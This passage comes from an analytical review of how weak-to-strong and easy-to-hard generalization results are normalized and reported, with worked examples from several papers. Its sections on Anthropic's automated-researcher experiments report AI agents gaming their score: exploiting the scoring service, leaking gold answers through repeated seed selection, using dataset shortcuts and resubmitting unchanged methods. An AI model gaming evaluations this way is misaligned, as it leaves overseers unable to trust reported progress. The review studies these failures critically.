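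Canavan and colleagues then made the tasks harder for bootstrapped prompting and several related methods. In one test, each GSM8K problem came with a correct and an incorrect solution, and the prompt said that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. In another test, models judged whether political statements were true. Nearly every method produced labels that fit the speakers' political leaning better than they fit the facts.

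Label-free methods also performed poorly when failures were rare. When at least 99% of the training examples were harmless computer commands, none distinguished malicious commands from harmless ones with a ROC AUC above 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing. In tests that mixed math with political opinions, the methods were about as confident about the opinions, which have no correct answer, as about the math.

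These experiments did not include ICM or any method that finetunes the whole model, so they are indirect evidence about Wen and colleagues' results. They do suggest that a method can match gold labels on ordinary benchmarks but fall well short of them when something other than the truth stands out to the model, and nobody would notice this shortfall without gold labels.

### Reinforcement learning as the ceiling

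Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, replaced the usual ceiling with a model trained by reinforcement learning. Such a model attempts many problems and gets a reward when its final answer is correct. Their score, reasoning gap recovered (RGR), otherwise has the same form as PGR:

RGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong model after reinforcement learning − weak supervisor)

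The weak supervisors had also been trained with reinforcement learning, and the students learned by imitating their written reasoning. This ceiling is useful for measuring how much of the benefit of reinforcement learning a developer can get with less training time. For one student, imitation took about a twenty-fifth of the time. But reinforcement learning is just another training method, so a student could score above the ceiling.

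Yuan and colleagues report in their abstract that weak supervision recovers close to 94% of the gains from reinforcement learning. This figure comes from MATH, where the supervisor scored 59.0%, the student 79.0% and the ceiling model 80.2%. They obtained it by removing every solution with a wrong final answer, which requires knowing the correct answers. When they kept all the supervisor's solutions, the student scored 71.2%, for an RGR of 58%. When they trained the student only on solutions with wrong answers, it scored 70.2%, for an RGR of 53%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the way the supervisor set out its reasoning, not from its answers.

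The same student had an RGR of 117% on AMC, a set of 40 competition problems. It solved 25 and the ceiling model solved 23, so a difference of two problems put its RGR above 100%.

With a 14-billion-parameter student and a 7-billion-parameter supervisor, the gap on AMC was negative because the supervisor scored 65.0% and the ceiling model scored 60.0%. A student that scored 57.5%, worse than both, received an RGR of 150%, while a better student that scored 62.5% received 50%. The paper's results table includes both values, and a reader could easily mistake the 150% for a success.

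A 32-billion-parameter student with a 14-billion-parameter supervisor had the highest average RGR, 175%. With a 7-billion-parameter supervisor, the same model averaged 94%. Each average is the mean of the RGRs on five tests, so a small or negative gap between the supervisor and the ceiling on one test can distort it. On MinervaMath, one of the tests, the larger supervisor scored 47.8%, the ceiling model about 46.7% and the student 44.9%. The student scored lowest, but its RGR works out at about 267% because the gap was negative. The larger supervisor also raised the floor on every test except AMC. With the smaller supervisor's scores as the floors, the same student's average RGR would have been about 121%. Its mean accuracy over the five tests was 59.8%, almost the same as the ceiling model's, which works out at about 59.6%.

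### Comparing the student with a few correct labels

The second ratio in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, called the outperforming ratio, avoids the ceiling altogether:

outperforming ratio = error of the directly trained model / error of the student

The directly trained model is the strong model trained on the same limited set of correct labels that the weak supervisor learned from. A value above 1 therefore means that using those labels to train a supervisor produced a better strong model than training the strong model on them directly.

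The paper treats training as linear regression, in which each model uses a limited number of features. The correct labels contain random noise, and the supervisor picks up errors from it. Where the models share features, the student copies these errors. Errors in features that only the supervisor uses look like random noise to the student, so they average out over many examples. If the models' features are good enough to represent the task perfectly, the student's mean squared error is

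σ² / (n − w − 1) · [o + (s / N)(w − o)]

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the correct labels, n is the number of correct labels, and N is the number of weak labels. The supervisor uses w features, the student uses s, and o measures their overlap. The supervisor's error is σ²w / (n − w − 1), the directly trained model's is σ²s / (n − s − 1), and the ceiling model's is σ²s / (N + n).

The next table uses w = 200 and s = 100 from one of the paper's experiments. The sample sizes, n = 401 and N = 10,000, are invented, and σ² is 1.

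| | Overlap of 90 | Overlap of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor's error | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Student's error | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Error after direct training on 401 correct labels | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Ceiling model's error | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| PGR | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Outperforming ratio | 0.73 | 5.6 |

With the larger overlap, the student recovers more than half the gap, but training the strong model directly on the 401 correct labels would have been better. The paper's simulations showed the same pattern. Students with an overlap of 90 beat their supervisors but not the directly trained model. Students with an overlap of 10 could beat both, until there were enough correct labels for direct training to overtake them.

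The formulas also allow a PGR above 1. If the models share no features and there are 1,001 correct labels, the supervisor's error is 0.25, the student's is 0.0025 and the ceiling model's is 0.0091, for a PGR of 1.03. The correct labels are noisy, and the supervisor has averaged out much of that noise, so its labels are closer to the truth than the ones the ceiling model learns from. This is a mathematical version of the explanation that the gold labels are wrong, and it doesn't depend on chance or a badly tuned ceiling model.

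### A ceiling below the supervisor

A ceiling can also fail when every label is correct. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* analyzes a simplified problem in which a strong model without pretraining remains worse than its weak supervisor even after training on correct labels. In d dimensions, the strong model's random starting point has a correlation of about 1/√d with the hidden direction it must find, or 0.001 when d is one million. The supervisor's correlation stays above a fixed value however large d becomes.

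The proof applies to hard tasks, where linear and quadratic trends don't help predict the answer, and to training sets that grow only in proportion to d. The paper models pretraining as finding the strongest pattern in unlabeled data. If that pattern is close enough to the hidden direction, the strong model starts where training on even weak labels moves it toward the answer, until the supervisor's errors stop further progress.

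The researchers looked for a similar change in real models by testing 154 saved versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B from different points in pretraining. They trained each version to predict which chatbot responses people would prefer, using labels from a supervisor with about a billion parameters. Students from roughly the first 15 Pythia versions did poorly. Later ones improved and passed their supervisor, then their scores leveled off and fluctuated.

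These tests tracked the students, whereas the theorem about the ceiling concerns a model with no pretraining. Before using PGR for a model early in pretraining, a researcher would have to measure whether correct labels raise its score above the supervisor's.

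## Training on easier or different data: which test distribution sets the ceiling

In the experiments described so far, the weak supervisors labeled the same kinds of questions that appeared in the test, and got some wrong. People overseeing a capable model may instead be able to answer easy or familiar questions reliably, but need the model for questions that are harder or unlike any they have labeled. Researchers simulate this situation by training a model on correct answers to one kind of question and testing it on another. When the test questions are harder than the training questions, this is called easy-to-hard generalization.

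The usual ceiling in these experiments is the same model trained on correct answers to the harder or unfamiliar questions. A supervisor in real use would not have those answers. For cases where they are unavailable, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) suggests either learning to predict how well training generalizes without measuring it, or finding better ways to evaluate the task itself.

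### Supervision gap recovered

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, introduced a score for this setting, supervision gap recovered (SGR):

SGR = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised)

All three terms are the same model's accuracy on hard test questions. "Easy" is its accuracy after training on easy labeled examples, "hard" after training on the same number of hard ones, and "unsupervised" with no examples. Training here includes putting examples in the prompt.

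The researchers measured difficulty in seven ways. Six reflected difficulty for people: school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required, the length of the question, the length of the answer, and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh was how poorly smaller models predicted the correct answer. These measures correlated only weakly, so a question could be hard by one measure and easy by another.

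In the main experiments, Llama-2-70B received eight or ten examples in its prompt. The table shows SGR with 95% margins of error. ARC contains school science questions, the MMLU subset covers science, mathematics and computer science, and StrategyQA contains yes-or-no trivia questions that require combining several facts.

| Dataset and difficulty measure | Hard test questions | All test questions |
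|---|---|---|
| ARC, school grade | 0.96 ± 0.10 | 1.00 ± 0.09 |
| ARC, expert rating | 0.98 ± 0.36 | 0.96 ± 0.08 |
| ARC, kind of thinking | 1.00 ± 0.20 | 0.98 ± 0.08 |
| MMLU, high school or college | 0.97 ± 0.59 | 1.00 ± 0.27 |
| StrategyQA, reasoning steps | 0.72 ± 0.93 | 0.87 ± 0.32 |
| GSM8K, reasoning steps | 0.79 ± 0.60 | 0.98 ± 0.39 |

Hase and colleagues concluded that easy data usually recovers 70% to 100% of the gap, but that range leaves out the estimates' margins of error. On hard questions, only the ARC results rule out a recovery of less than half. The margin of error for StrategyQA runs from a small loss to well above the ceiling.

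On GSM8K, SGR rises from 0.79 to 0.98 when the test includes easy and medium questions. The higher figure fairly summarizes performance on the whole dataset, but the lower one is more relevant to oversight.

Recovery also fell when the training questions were much easier than the test questions. On college questions, SGR was 0.74 after training on eighth-grade science and 0.57 after training on third-grade science.

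### SGR with a different floor

Hase and colleagues used the untrained strong model as the floor because it could greatly outperform a trained weaker model. A lower floor would have made their results look better with the same models. OpenAI's main charts don't include a comparison with the untrained strong model.

Suppose the floor is the score from guessing, and *u* is the share of the distance from guessing to the ceiling that the untrained model already covers. The new score is then

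r = u + (1 − u) · SGR

The next table applies this to the paper's accuracies on each full dataset. The ceiling is the score after prompting with examples of mixed difficulty, and the last column shows what an SGR of 0.50 would become. For StrategyQA, "guessing" means always giving the more common answer.

| Dataset | Guessing | Untrained | Ceiling | u | SGR of 0.50 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
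| ARC | 25.0% | 85.9% | 91.8% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| MMLU subset | 25.0% | 48.3% | 56.8% | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| StrategyQA | 53.9% | 62.4% | 72.9% | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| GSM8K | 0% | 4.8% | 56.2% | 0.09 | 0.54 |

With guessing as the floor, training that taught the model nothing would still score 0.91 on ARC.

The untrained model's score can also be too low a floor. Llama-2-70B solved only 4.8% of GSM8K problems without examples and 56.2% with eight, and some of that gain may come from seeing how to lay out an answer. If a prompt that taught only the layout closed half the gap on hard problems, using its score as the floor would lower the SGR from 0.79 to 0.58. Hase and colleagues checked for this on MMLU and StrategyQA, using prompts with trivial questions such as the color of the sky, and found that accuracy depended on the difficulty of the examples and not just their format. They did not report this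 check for GSM8K, where the untrained score was lowest.

### Noisy labels and small training sets

Hard questions are more difficult to label correctly, so mistakes in the hard training data could lower the ceiling. Hase and colleagues tested this by corrupting labels in the MMLU subset, with an error rate twice as high for hard questions as for easy ones. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, training on easy data gave better results on hard questions than training on hard data did. SGR would then be above 1 because the ceiling had dropped below the score from training on easy data.

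The researchers added this noise themselves. In their main experiments, they used the datasets' original labels and did not measure how many were wrong, so the results do not show whether natural labeling errors lowered the ceiling.

The small amount of training data limited the ceiling. The prompts held at most ten examples, and the other training methods used 160, because the MMLU subset has only 603 college questions and most had to be kept for testing. An SGR near 1 therefore means that easy examples were about as useful as the same small number of hard ones. The model might have learned more from thousands of hard examples.

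*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses neither PGR nor SGR because models trained only on easy tasks sometimes beat models trained on every difficulty. The researchers trained a reward model on the easiest three of the five levels in MATH, then used it to score attempts at harder problems without known answers. Reinforcement learning with these scores brought a 7-billion-parameter model to 34.0% on 500 test problems of all levels, while finetuning a model of the same size on worked solutions from every level gave 31.4%. With the finetuned model as the ceiling, the easy-data method would have had a normalized score above 1, partly because the two models were trained in different ways.

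### Easy chess puzzles and the choice of test set

Burns and colleagues ran easy-to-hard tests in an appendix to their weak-to-strong paper. Their chess puzzles have Elo ratings, which rise when people fail to solve them. They trained models on the correct moves for puzzles rated no higher than a cutoff between 800 and 1300, and counted puzzles rated 2000 or more as hard.

The trained models beat the untrained ones on the test set as a whole. They generalized somewhat, often improving on puzzles rated 1500 or higher, but on the hardest puzzles they did about as well as the untrained models or slightly worse.

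An invented example shows how much the test set can matter. Suppose 80% of the test puzzles are ordinary and 20% are hard:

| | Ordinary | Hard | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 50% | 20% | 44% |
| Trained on easy puzzles | 65% | 18% | 55.6% |
| Trained on all puzzles | 70% | 30% | 62% |
| Normalized score | 0.75 | −0.20 | 0.64 |

Easy training recovered almost two thirds of the gap on the whole test but made the model worse on the puzzles that motivated the experiment, so reporting only the whole-test result would hide the decline.

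Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found a similar pattern on six language and reasoning benchmarks. They estimated each question's difficulty from the answers of more than 4,000 models, sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty, and trained a model on one group at a time. Accuracy improved most on groups close in difficulty to the training group. As the difference in difficulty grew, accuracy sometimes fell below its level before training. They reported results as the change in points from the model's accuracy before training and did not use a ceiling.

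Kordi and colleagues see their results as a challenge to Hase and colleagues. They attribute the disagreement partly to human measures of difficulty, which barely correlated with difficulty for models on most datasets. The floors also differ, because Kordi and colleagues started with models of up to 14 billion parameters that developers had already trained to follow instructions. Examples could therefore improve these models less than they improved the base version of Llama-2-70B. The hardest group may also contain many questions with wrong answer keys, since even good models would appear to fail them.

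Difficulty for models is the better measure for studying how far a model's abilities extend, but difficulty for people matters more for oversight because it determines which questions a human supervisor can label.

### Reward models on new preference data

The studies of easy data use correct labels but change the questions between training and testing, while OpenAI's main experiments use weak labels and keep the same kind of questions. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* uses weak labels and also changes the questions. It uses three datasets of preferences for helpful responses and three for harmless ones. Each supervisor and its student learned from one dataset, and the researchers tested the two models on that dataset and on the other two in the same category. With two model families, this made 12 tests on the original domain and 24 on new ones.

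The paper's own method, anchoring, penalizes changes in the student's internal representations of responses, to preserve useful features from pretraining. Anchored students slightly beat the ceiling on their original domain, but on new domains they fell an average of 5.45 points short of strong models trained on gold labels from those domains.

To find out where this shortfall came from, the paper compares three accuracies on the new domain:

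- *t*, for a strong model trained on gold labels from the new domain
- *g*, for a strong model trained on gold labels from the original domain
- *s*, for the student trained on weak labels from the original domain

Adding and subtracting *g* splits the shortfall:

t − s = (t − g) + (g − s)

The difference t − g is the cost of changing domain even with gold labels, and g − s is the added cost of weak supervision. For anchoring, the averages are 5.45 = 5.22 + 0.23. The cost of changing domain is the same for every method because it does not involve the student:

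| Method | Gap on original domain | Gap on new domains | Cost of changing domain | Added cost of weak supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 1.01 | 6.37 | 5.22 | 1.15 |
| Confidence loss | 1.56 | 6.27 | 5.22 | 1.05 |
| SEAM | 8.73 | 8.05 | 5.22 | 2.83 |
| Anchoring | −0.11 | 5.45 | 5.22 | 0.23 |

In SEAM, the strong model writes reasons for preferring a response and the weak supervisor makes the final choice.

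The added loss with anchoring averaged only 0.23 points, but based on the paper's accuracies, it ranged from −5.2 to 4.8 points across tests and was negative in 11 of the 24 cases. The gold-label models also appear to have been trained without anchoring. If so, the 0.23 average combines the harm from weak labels with the benefit of anchoring. The 1.15-point loss with plain training is a cleaner estimate of the accuracy lost to weak labels.

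The split also depends on which change comes first. The other order is to switch from gold to weak labels within the new domain, then change the domain of the weakly trained student. For anchoring, this order attributes −0.11 points to weak supervision and 5.56 to the change of domain, which leads to much the same conclusion. For SEAM, it attributes 8.73 points to weak supervision instead of 2.83, and −0.68 to the change of domain, because SEAM students did so badly on their own domains that students from other domains did slightly better.

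### When the new domain's ceiling is too low

On PKU-SafeRLHF, one of the harmlessness datasets, training on gold labels from the same dataset gave a poor ceiling. The Llama model trained this way scored 89.28% on the test, but it scored 96.48% when trained on gold labels from RAIL, a different dataset less than a third as large. Even the one-billion-parameter supervisor trained on RAIL scored 93.62%.

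The score drop from changing domain was therefore negative in all four comparisons with PKU-SafeRLHF as the new domain. Without these comparisons, the average drop rises from 5.22 to 7.41 points. The paper does not explain the negative drops, which could come from noisy training labels or unsuitable training settings.

Changing datasets can also change the definition of a good response. UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4's ratings, while Anthropic's come from people. The prompts and response styles also differ, and *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* does not separate these factors. Some of the 5.22 points may reflect disagreement between the two datasets' labelers, which better generalization could not remove.

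### Which ceiling to use

For one pair of datasets, the two ceilings differ by almost 12 percentage points. A Llama student trained with anchoring on HelpSteer3, a dataset of helpful responses, scored 61.15% on Anthropic's helpfulness data, compared with 52.96% for its supervisor. Gold labels from HelpSteer3 gave a ceiling of 60.98%, so PGR is 1.02. Gold labels from Anthropic's data gave a ceiling of 72.64%, which lowers PGR to 0.42.

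The averages differ even more. Anchored students beat their supervisors by an average of about 3.4 points across the 24 tests on new domains. Dividing this by the average gap between supervisor and ceiling gives 0.94 when the ceiling uses gold labels from the original domain and 0.38 when it uses gold labels from the new one.

Training the student on gold labels from the original domain gives the right ceiling for measuring how much the weak labels harmed it. If a developer can only collect data from that domain, the comparison also shows whether better labels would help. A score of 0.94 suggests that better labels would add little on average, even though the model may perform poorly on the new domain.

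The ceiling should come from a model trained on gold labels from the new domain if the question is how much performance the developer loses by having no reliable labels there. A score of 0.38 against that ceiling suggests that collecting some gold labels would help considerably. SGR uses this kind of ceiling, with hard questions as the new domain.

The right comparison also depends on what the student trained on. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, a supervisor trained on ordinary photographs, then labeled blurred or otherwise corrupted ones for the student to train on. The ceiling model trained on the same corrupted images with gold labels, so the gap between it and the student isolates the harm from bad labels. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of corruption.

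When a real task lacks reliable labels, a developer has to rely on tests that pose similar difficulties. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell malicious computer commands from harmless ones. The probe reached a ROC AUC of 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one, so a good test result with one model may not hold for another.

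## Automated researchers at Anthropic: a normalized score as the target of optimization

Researchers usually calculate performance gap recovered (PGR) to judge a method they have already developed. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents developed the methods and received a PGR score for every attempt. Their only task was to raise that score.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes nine agents, each running Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own workspace for writing code and training models, and all nine shared their findings and code. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which is about eight times as large.

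The researchers built three datasets of two-option questions: which of two chat responses is better, whether a solution to a math problem is correct, and whether a program is correct. Each dataset has one test from the same source as the training data and another from a different or harder source. For chat, the training data came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and the second test came from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. The agents worked on the chat dataset, and the researchers kept the math and code datasets for later tests.

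The agents did not have the correct answers. They sent their predictions to a remote scoring service, which returned a PGR. Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods and had reached a best PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, using 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about $18,000.

### How many points 0.23 and 0.97 represent

Wen and colleagues give these results as PGR, without the accuracies of the supervisor, the student or the ceiling model, so readers can't convert them into percentage points. The supervisor did better than chance on two-option questions, so the gap between it and the ceiling model must be under 50 points. If the gap was 10 points, the researchers' best method gained 2.3 points over the supervisor and the agents' best gained 9.7. If it was 30 points, the gains were 6.9 and 29.1. Anthropic released the code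 and data, so others could measure the missing accuracies.

The 0.97 covers both chat tests. The ceiling model presumably learned from gold labels for the HelpSteer data, because the other two sources supplied only test questions. This ceiling therefore leaves out any loss from having no gold labels from those two sources.

The effort behind the ceiling matters too. Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail, and the best of these had a PGR of 0.93. It first searches the strong model's activations for a direction that separates better responses from worse ones and gives the opposite verdict when the two responses are swapped. The weak labels determine which end of this direction means "better" and help set how much each training example counts. After a round of ordinary training, the method tries small random changes to the student's weights and moves toward those that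 make the student's verdicts more confident and more consistent when the responses are swapped. It repeats this process with 16 random seeds and averages the students' answers, leaving out the most extreme.

Averaging 16 models would probably improve results with correct labels as well. If Anthropic's ceiling was a single model trained in the ordinary way, part of the 0.93 comes from averaging. The agents spent 800 hours improving the student, and Wen and colleagues describe no similar effort to improve the ceiling.

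### The untrained model and the human baseline

Wen and colleagues also tested the strong model without training it, using a prompt that Anthropic had carefully optimized for its own pretrained models. They write that most of their baselines had a PGR of around 0.2, and that the untrained model did much worse on code than on math.

Suppose the untrained model's PGR on the chat dataset was 0.20. Using its score as the floor would lower the agents' result only slightly, from 0.97 to 0.96, but would lower the researchers' result from 0.23 to 0.04, because a week of tuning would have added very little to a good prompt.

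Several of the agents' methods rely heavily on the strong model's own preferences, which Wen and colleagues deliberately allowed. The study also lacks a comparison with the same methods trained on random labels instead of weak ones, which would show how much the supervisor contributed. The earlier success of training without labels suggests that the supervisor could have contributed little on some datasets.

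The two efforts were not closely matched. If the two researchers each worked eight hours a day for seven days, they put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started with the researchers' implementations.

One of the agents' simpler methods trains the student first on the half of the examples about which the supervisor is most confident, then on all of them at half the learning rate. It reached a PGR of 0.68, while the human researchers had tried training on confident weak labels and got no more than 0.23. Either details of the training procedure matter a great deal, in which case more tuning would have helped the researchers too, or choosing the best of many attempts inflated the 0.68. Either way, 0.23 is a poor estimate of what people could achieve on this problem.

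People also contributed to the agents' score. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. A second team of nine agents without these directions soon settled on similar ideas. According to Anthropic, this second team's PGR was almost triple the human baseline, or just under 0.69. The directions may therefore have added about 0.3 to the PGR, although with only one team of each kind, we can't tell how much of the difference was chance.

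### Choosing the luckiest runs

The agents could use the scoring service without limit. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made their test set "essentially" a validation set, meaning data used to choose between methods. An agent that keeps its highest-scoring version will tend to keep one that happened to suit those questions.

Random seeds show how large the effect can be. Suppose an agent trains the same method *k* times with different seeds, and the resulting accuracies follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. On average, choosing the best run raises PGR by

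m · σ / (c − w)

Here c − w is the gap between ceiling and supervisor, and m is the average number of standard deviations by which the best of *k* runs exceeds the mean. For 20 runs m is about 1.9, and for 100 runs it is about 2.5. If σ is one point and the gap is 10 points, then with no change in method, the best of 20 runs has a PGR about 0.19 higher than a typical run, and the best of 100 about 0.25 higher.

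Part of that rise would disappear on new questions, but the rest would remain because some runs do produce better models. However, the agent used the correct answers to find those models, as in the early stopping that Burns and colleagues did not count as a valid method.

Repeating the selection makes the problem worse. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, kept the one that scored best, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process. Each round passed a little more information from the correct answers into the training data. Some agents also exploited weaknesses in the scoring service.

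Anthropic disqualified the entries it identified as cheating, but the 0.97 is still affected by the milder bias from choosing the best of many legitimate attempts. Limiting submissions did little to prevent cheating unless the limit was very strict, around 10 submissions in hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions more carefully and used the same tricks.

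### High scores without a supervisor

PGR compares accuracies, so it rises whenever the student answers more questions correctly, whether or not the weak labels contributed. On the math dataset, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it could ignore the supervisor and mark solutions correct if they reached that answer.

For example, if the supervisor scored 60%, the ceiling model 85% and this rule 80%, the PGR would be 0.80. That would normally mean that weak supervision had brought out most of the strong model's ability, but here neither the supervisor nor the strong model contributed to the rule's 80%.

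The code dataset had other shortcuts. The researchers had balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, so that agents could not use difficulty alone to predict the answer. But the programs came from several language models. One agent grouped the programs by the model that had probably written them, then exploited the fact that some groups contained more correct programs than others. Agents also wrote and ran tests for the programs, which is a sensible way to check code but not a form of weak supervision.

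Testing on data from a new source is the usual way to catch shortcuts, but it failed here. Methods that relied on these patterns also got high PGRs on the harder math and code tests. This makes sense for math, because the most common answer can be a good guess on competition problems too. Wen and colleagues conclude that researchers should let agents work on several datasets at once, then test the resulting methods on entirely new ones.

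### Transfer to math, code and Claude Sonnet 4

The researchers ran such a test on two methods that the agents had developed on the chat dataset. They allowed changes to settings such as the learning rate, but not to the methods themselves. The supervisor and student models stayed the same.

| Method | PGR on math | PGR on code |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' best method | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | 0.75 | Below 0 |

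The 0.94 is good evidence that the best method's score on the chat dataset was more than luck or a quirk of that dataset. On code, the same method recovered only half as much of the gap, though that was still double the best human-tuned baseline. The second method depends on the untrained strong model's predictions, which were much weaker on code, and it left the student worse than its supervisor on that task. Changing the task therefore changed its PGR by more than 0.75. If the researchers used PGR to choose the settings for each new dataset, that may also have raised these scores somewhat.

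The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences for helpful chat responses. The method first asks the untrained strong model which response is better, using several prompts and showing the responses in both orders. It then estimates how often the weak supervisor errs on different kinds of examples and uses Bayes' rule to combine each weak label with the strong model's preference into a probability that one response is better. The student trains on these probabilities, and its predictions help improve them for a second round.

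With Sonnet 4, this method gained 0.5 points on held-out data, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the strong model's initial preferences, which were too weak to correct the supervisor's labels when they asked it to answer simply "A" or "B". They suspect that they failed to elicit the model's knowledge, and that letting it reason before answering might have worked better. They also see the result as a sign that the agents' methods exploit features of particular models and datasets, which a new setting may lack.

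The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the results "vanished in production". This fairly describes one trial, but that trial is little evidence of how the agents' best work would perform. Anthropic's summary and The Decoder both call the method tested on Sonnet 4 the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat dataset. Nobody has reported a production test of the method that scored 0.97.

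The trial's result is also in points, with no ceiling from a model trained on correct labels, so readers can't tell whether the method failed to recover much or there was little to recover.

### Is evaluation the bottleneck?

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. If agents can improve almost any score, people need to find scores that agents can raise only by making real progress. Anthropic is more cautious in its summary, writing that evaluation "could become" the core bottleneck. It also notes that the problem was unusually easy to automate because success was measured by one objective number.

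*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, cites the experiment as an example of agents optimizing against alignment metrics while people set the targets. People still have to judge whether the agents have improved the property a metric is supposed to measure or only raised the score. The critics argue that this is hard because nobody can safely give a powerful AI the chance to cause serious harm just to see what it does. Researchers therefore have to rely on proxies such as honesty tests, and they may misjudge what the proxies show. Optimization increases the danger because the mistakes that survive it tend to be those reviewers are least likely to notice.

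Wen and colleagues and their critics both see evaluation as the hard part, but they disagree about how far better metrics can solve the problem. Wen and colleagues hope that a general weak-to-strong method could eventually train agents to evaluate work that has no clear measure of success. The critics reply that nobody could measure whether the method still worked on such tasks, so someone would first have to predict whether it would.

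The experiment gives the critics some support. None of the researchers predicted the agents' tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to block the old ones. But the researchers did discover these tricks, and they found the agents' methods much quicker to understand and verify than to invent. They had gold labels and readable code, however, and they expect some future methods to be harder to verify.

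### A perfect score as the ceiling in the follow-up

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents a different task. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks. There was no weak supervisor. For each benchmark, the score was

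closed fraction = (trained model − untrained model) / (1 − untrained model)

The floor is the same model before training, a baseline that PGR leaves out. The ceiling is a perfect score on the benchmark, so a badly tuned reference model can't inflate the result, and no model can score above 1. According to the charts in the first version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the agents closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking and 26% for sycophancy. Nobody knows how close to perfect a two-billion-parameter model can get on those tests, so these figures don't show that the sycophancy methods were worse.

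The researchers used only benchmarks on which the untrained model scored between 0.05 and 0.9. The upper limit keeps the denominator above 0.1, and the lower one excludes tests that the model may fail because it lacks the ability. Both limits depend only on the floor, not on any method's results. Small gaps can still be noisy. A benchmark could have as few as 25 test cases, and at that size a score of 0.9 has a standard error of 0.06, more than half the remaining gap. Most benchmarks were much larger, with an average of around 200 cases.

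For each kind of behavior, the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks. The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 of the gaps has an ordinary average of 0.60 but a geometric mean of 0.42. If a method leaves even one benchmark unimproved, its overall score is 0. This makes it hard to get a high score by exploiting a single test, but a method that leaves one benchmark unchanged gets the same 0 as one that makes all of them worse.

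The follow-up also fixed a weakness of the April experiment by keeping one benchmark for each behavior entirely hidden, so the agents never received a score from it. The method that scored highest on the visible benchmarks beat the untrained model on the hidden one in all ten cases. When agents optimized only one benchmark, the result did not generalize.

Luck could still inflate the scores. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score. Chen and colleagues excluded the cheating attempts but acknowledge that the best score among roughly 150 methods remains biased upward.

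This bias affects the comparison with people. The researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human ideas 20%, but the 85% is an average of the best methods from several runs, while the 20% is an average of all the human ideas for that behavior. Anthropic puts the agents' best method only 20% ahead of the best human idea. Chen and colleagues don't treat either result as a direct contest, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing the results.

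The closed fraction also leaves out damage to the model's other abilities. To limit this damage, the researchers rejected methods that clearly lowered scores on general knowledge, math or following instructions, but the check was loose enough to allow drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The first version's abstract described the methods as "preserving general capability", which the later version changed to "largely preserving". The later version also dropped a claim that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works, and refers instead to evaluations specified in advance. People chose those evaluations, and the critics at the AI Security Institute worry about that judgment.

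One last experiment includes a trained model as a reference. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The score came from Petri, a tool in which one AI model tests another's behavior in simulated conversations. The agent closed 65% of the gap between the early version and a perfect score, while the released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. If the released model were the ceiling, the agent's result would be 0.90. This higher figure comes closer to showing whether an agent can replace the usual training, but it overstates the agent's performance because the agent chose its best solution from more than 50 using the same kind of audit that produced the final score.

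## Debate experiments: unaided judges and one-sided advice as baselines

Most debate experiments score the judge and don't train a student. The judge's verdicts would become the training signal if developers used debate to train a model. Researchers have mainly compared debate with two baselines, the judge answering alone and the judge advised by a single consultant.

### Hiding the text from the judge

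To imitate supervising a more capable model, an experiment needs debaters who can do something the judge cannot. Early experiments gave debaters this advantage by hiding information from the judge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* used hard questions from QuALITY, the reading test in Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the question, two possible answers, the debaters' arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine.

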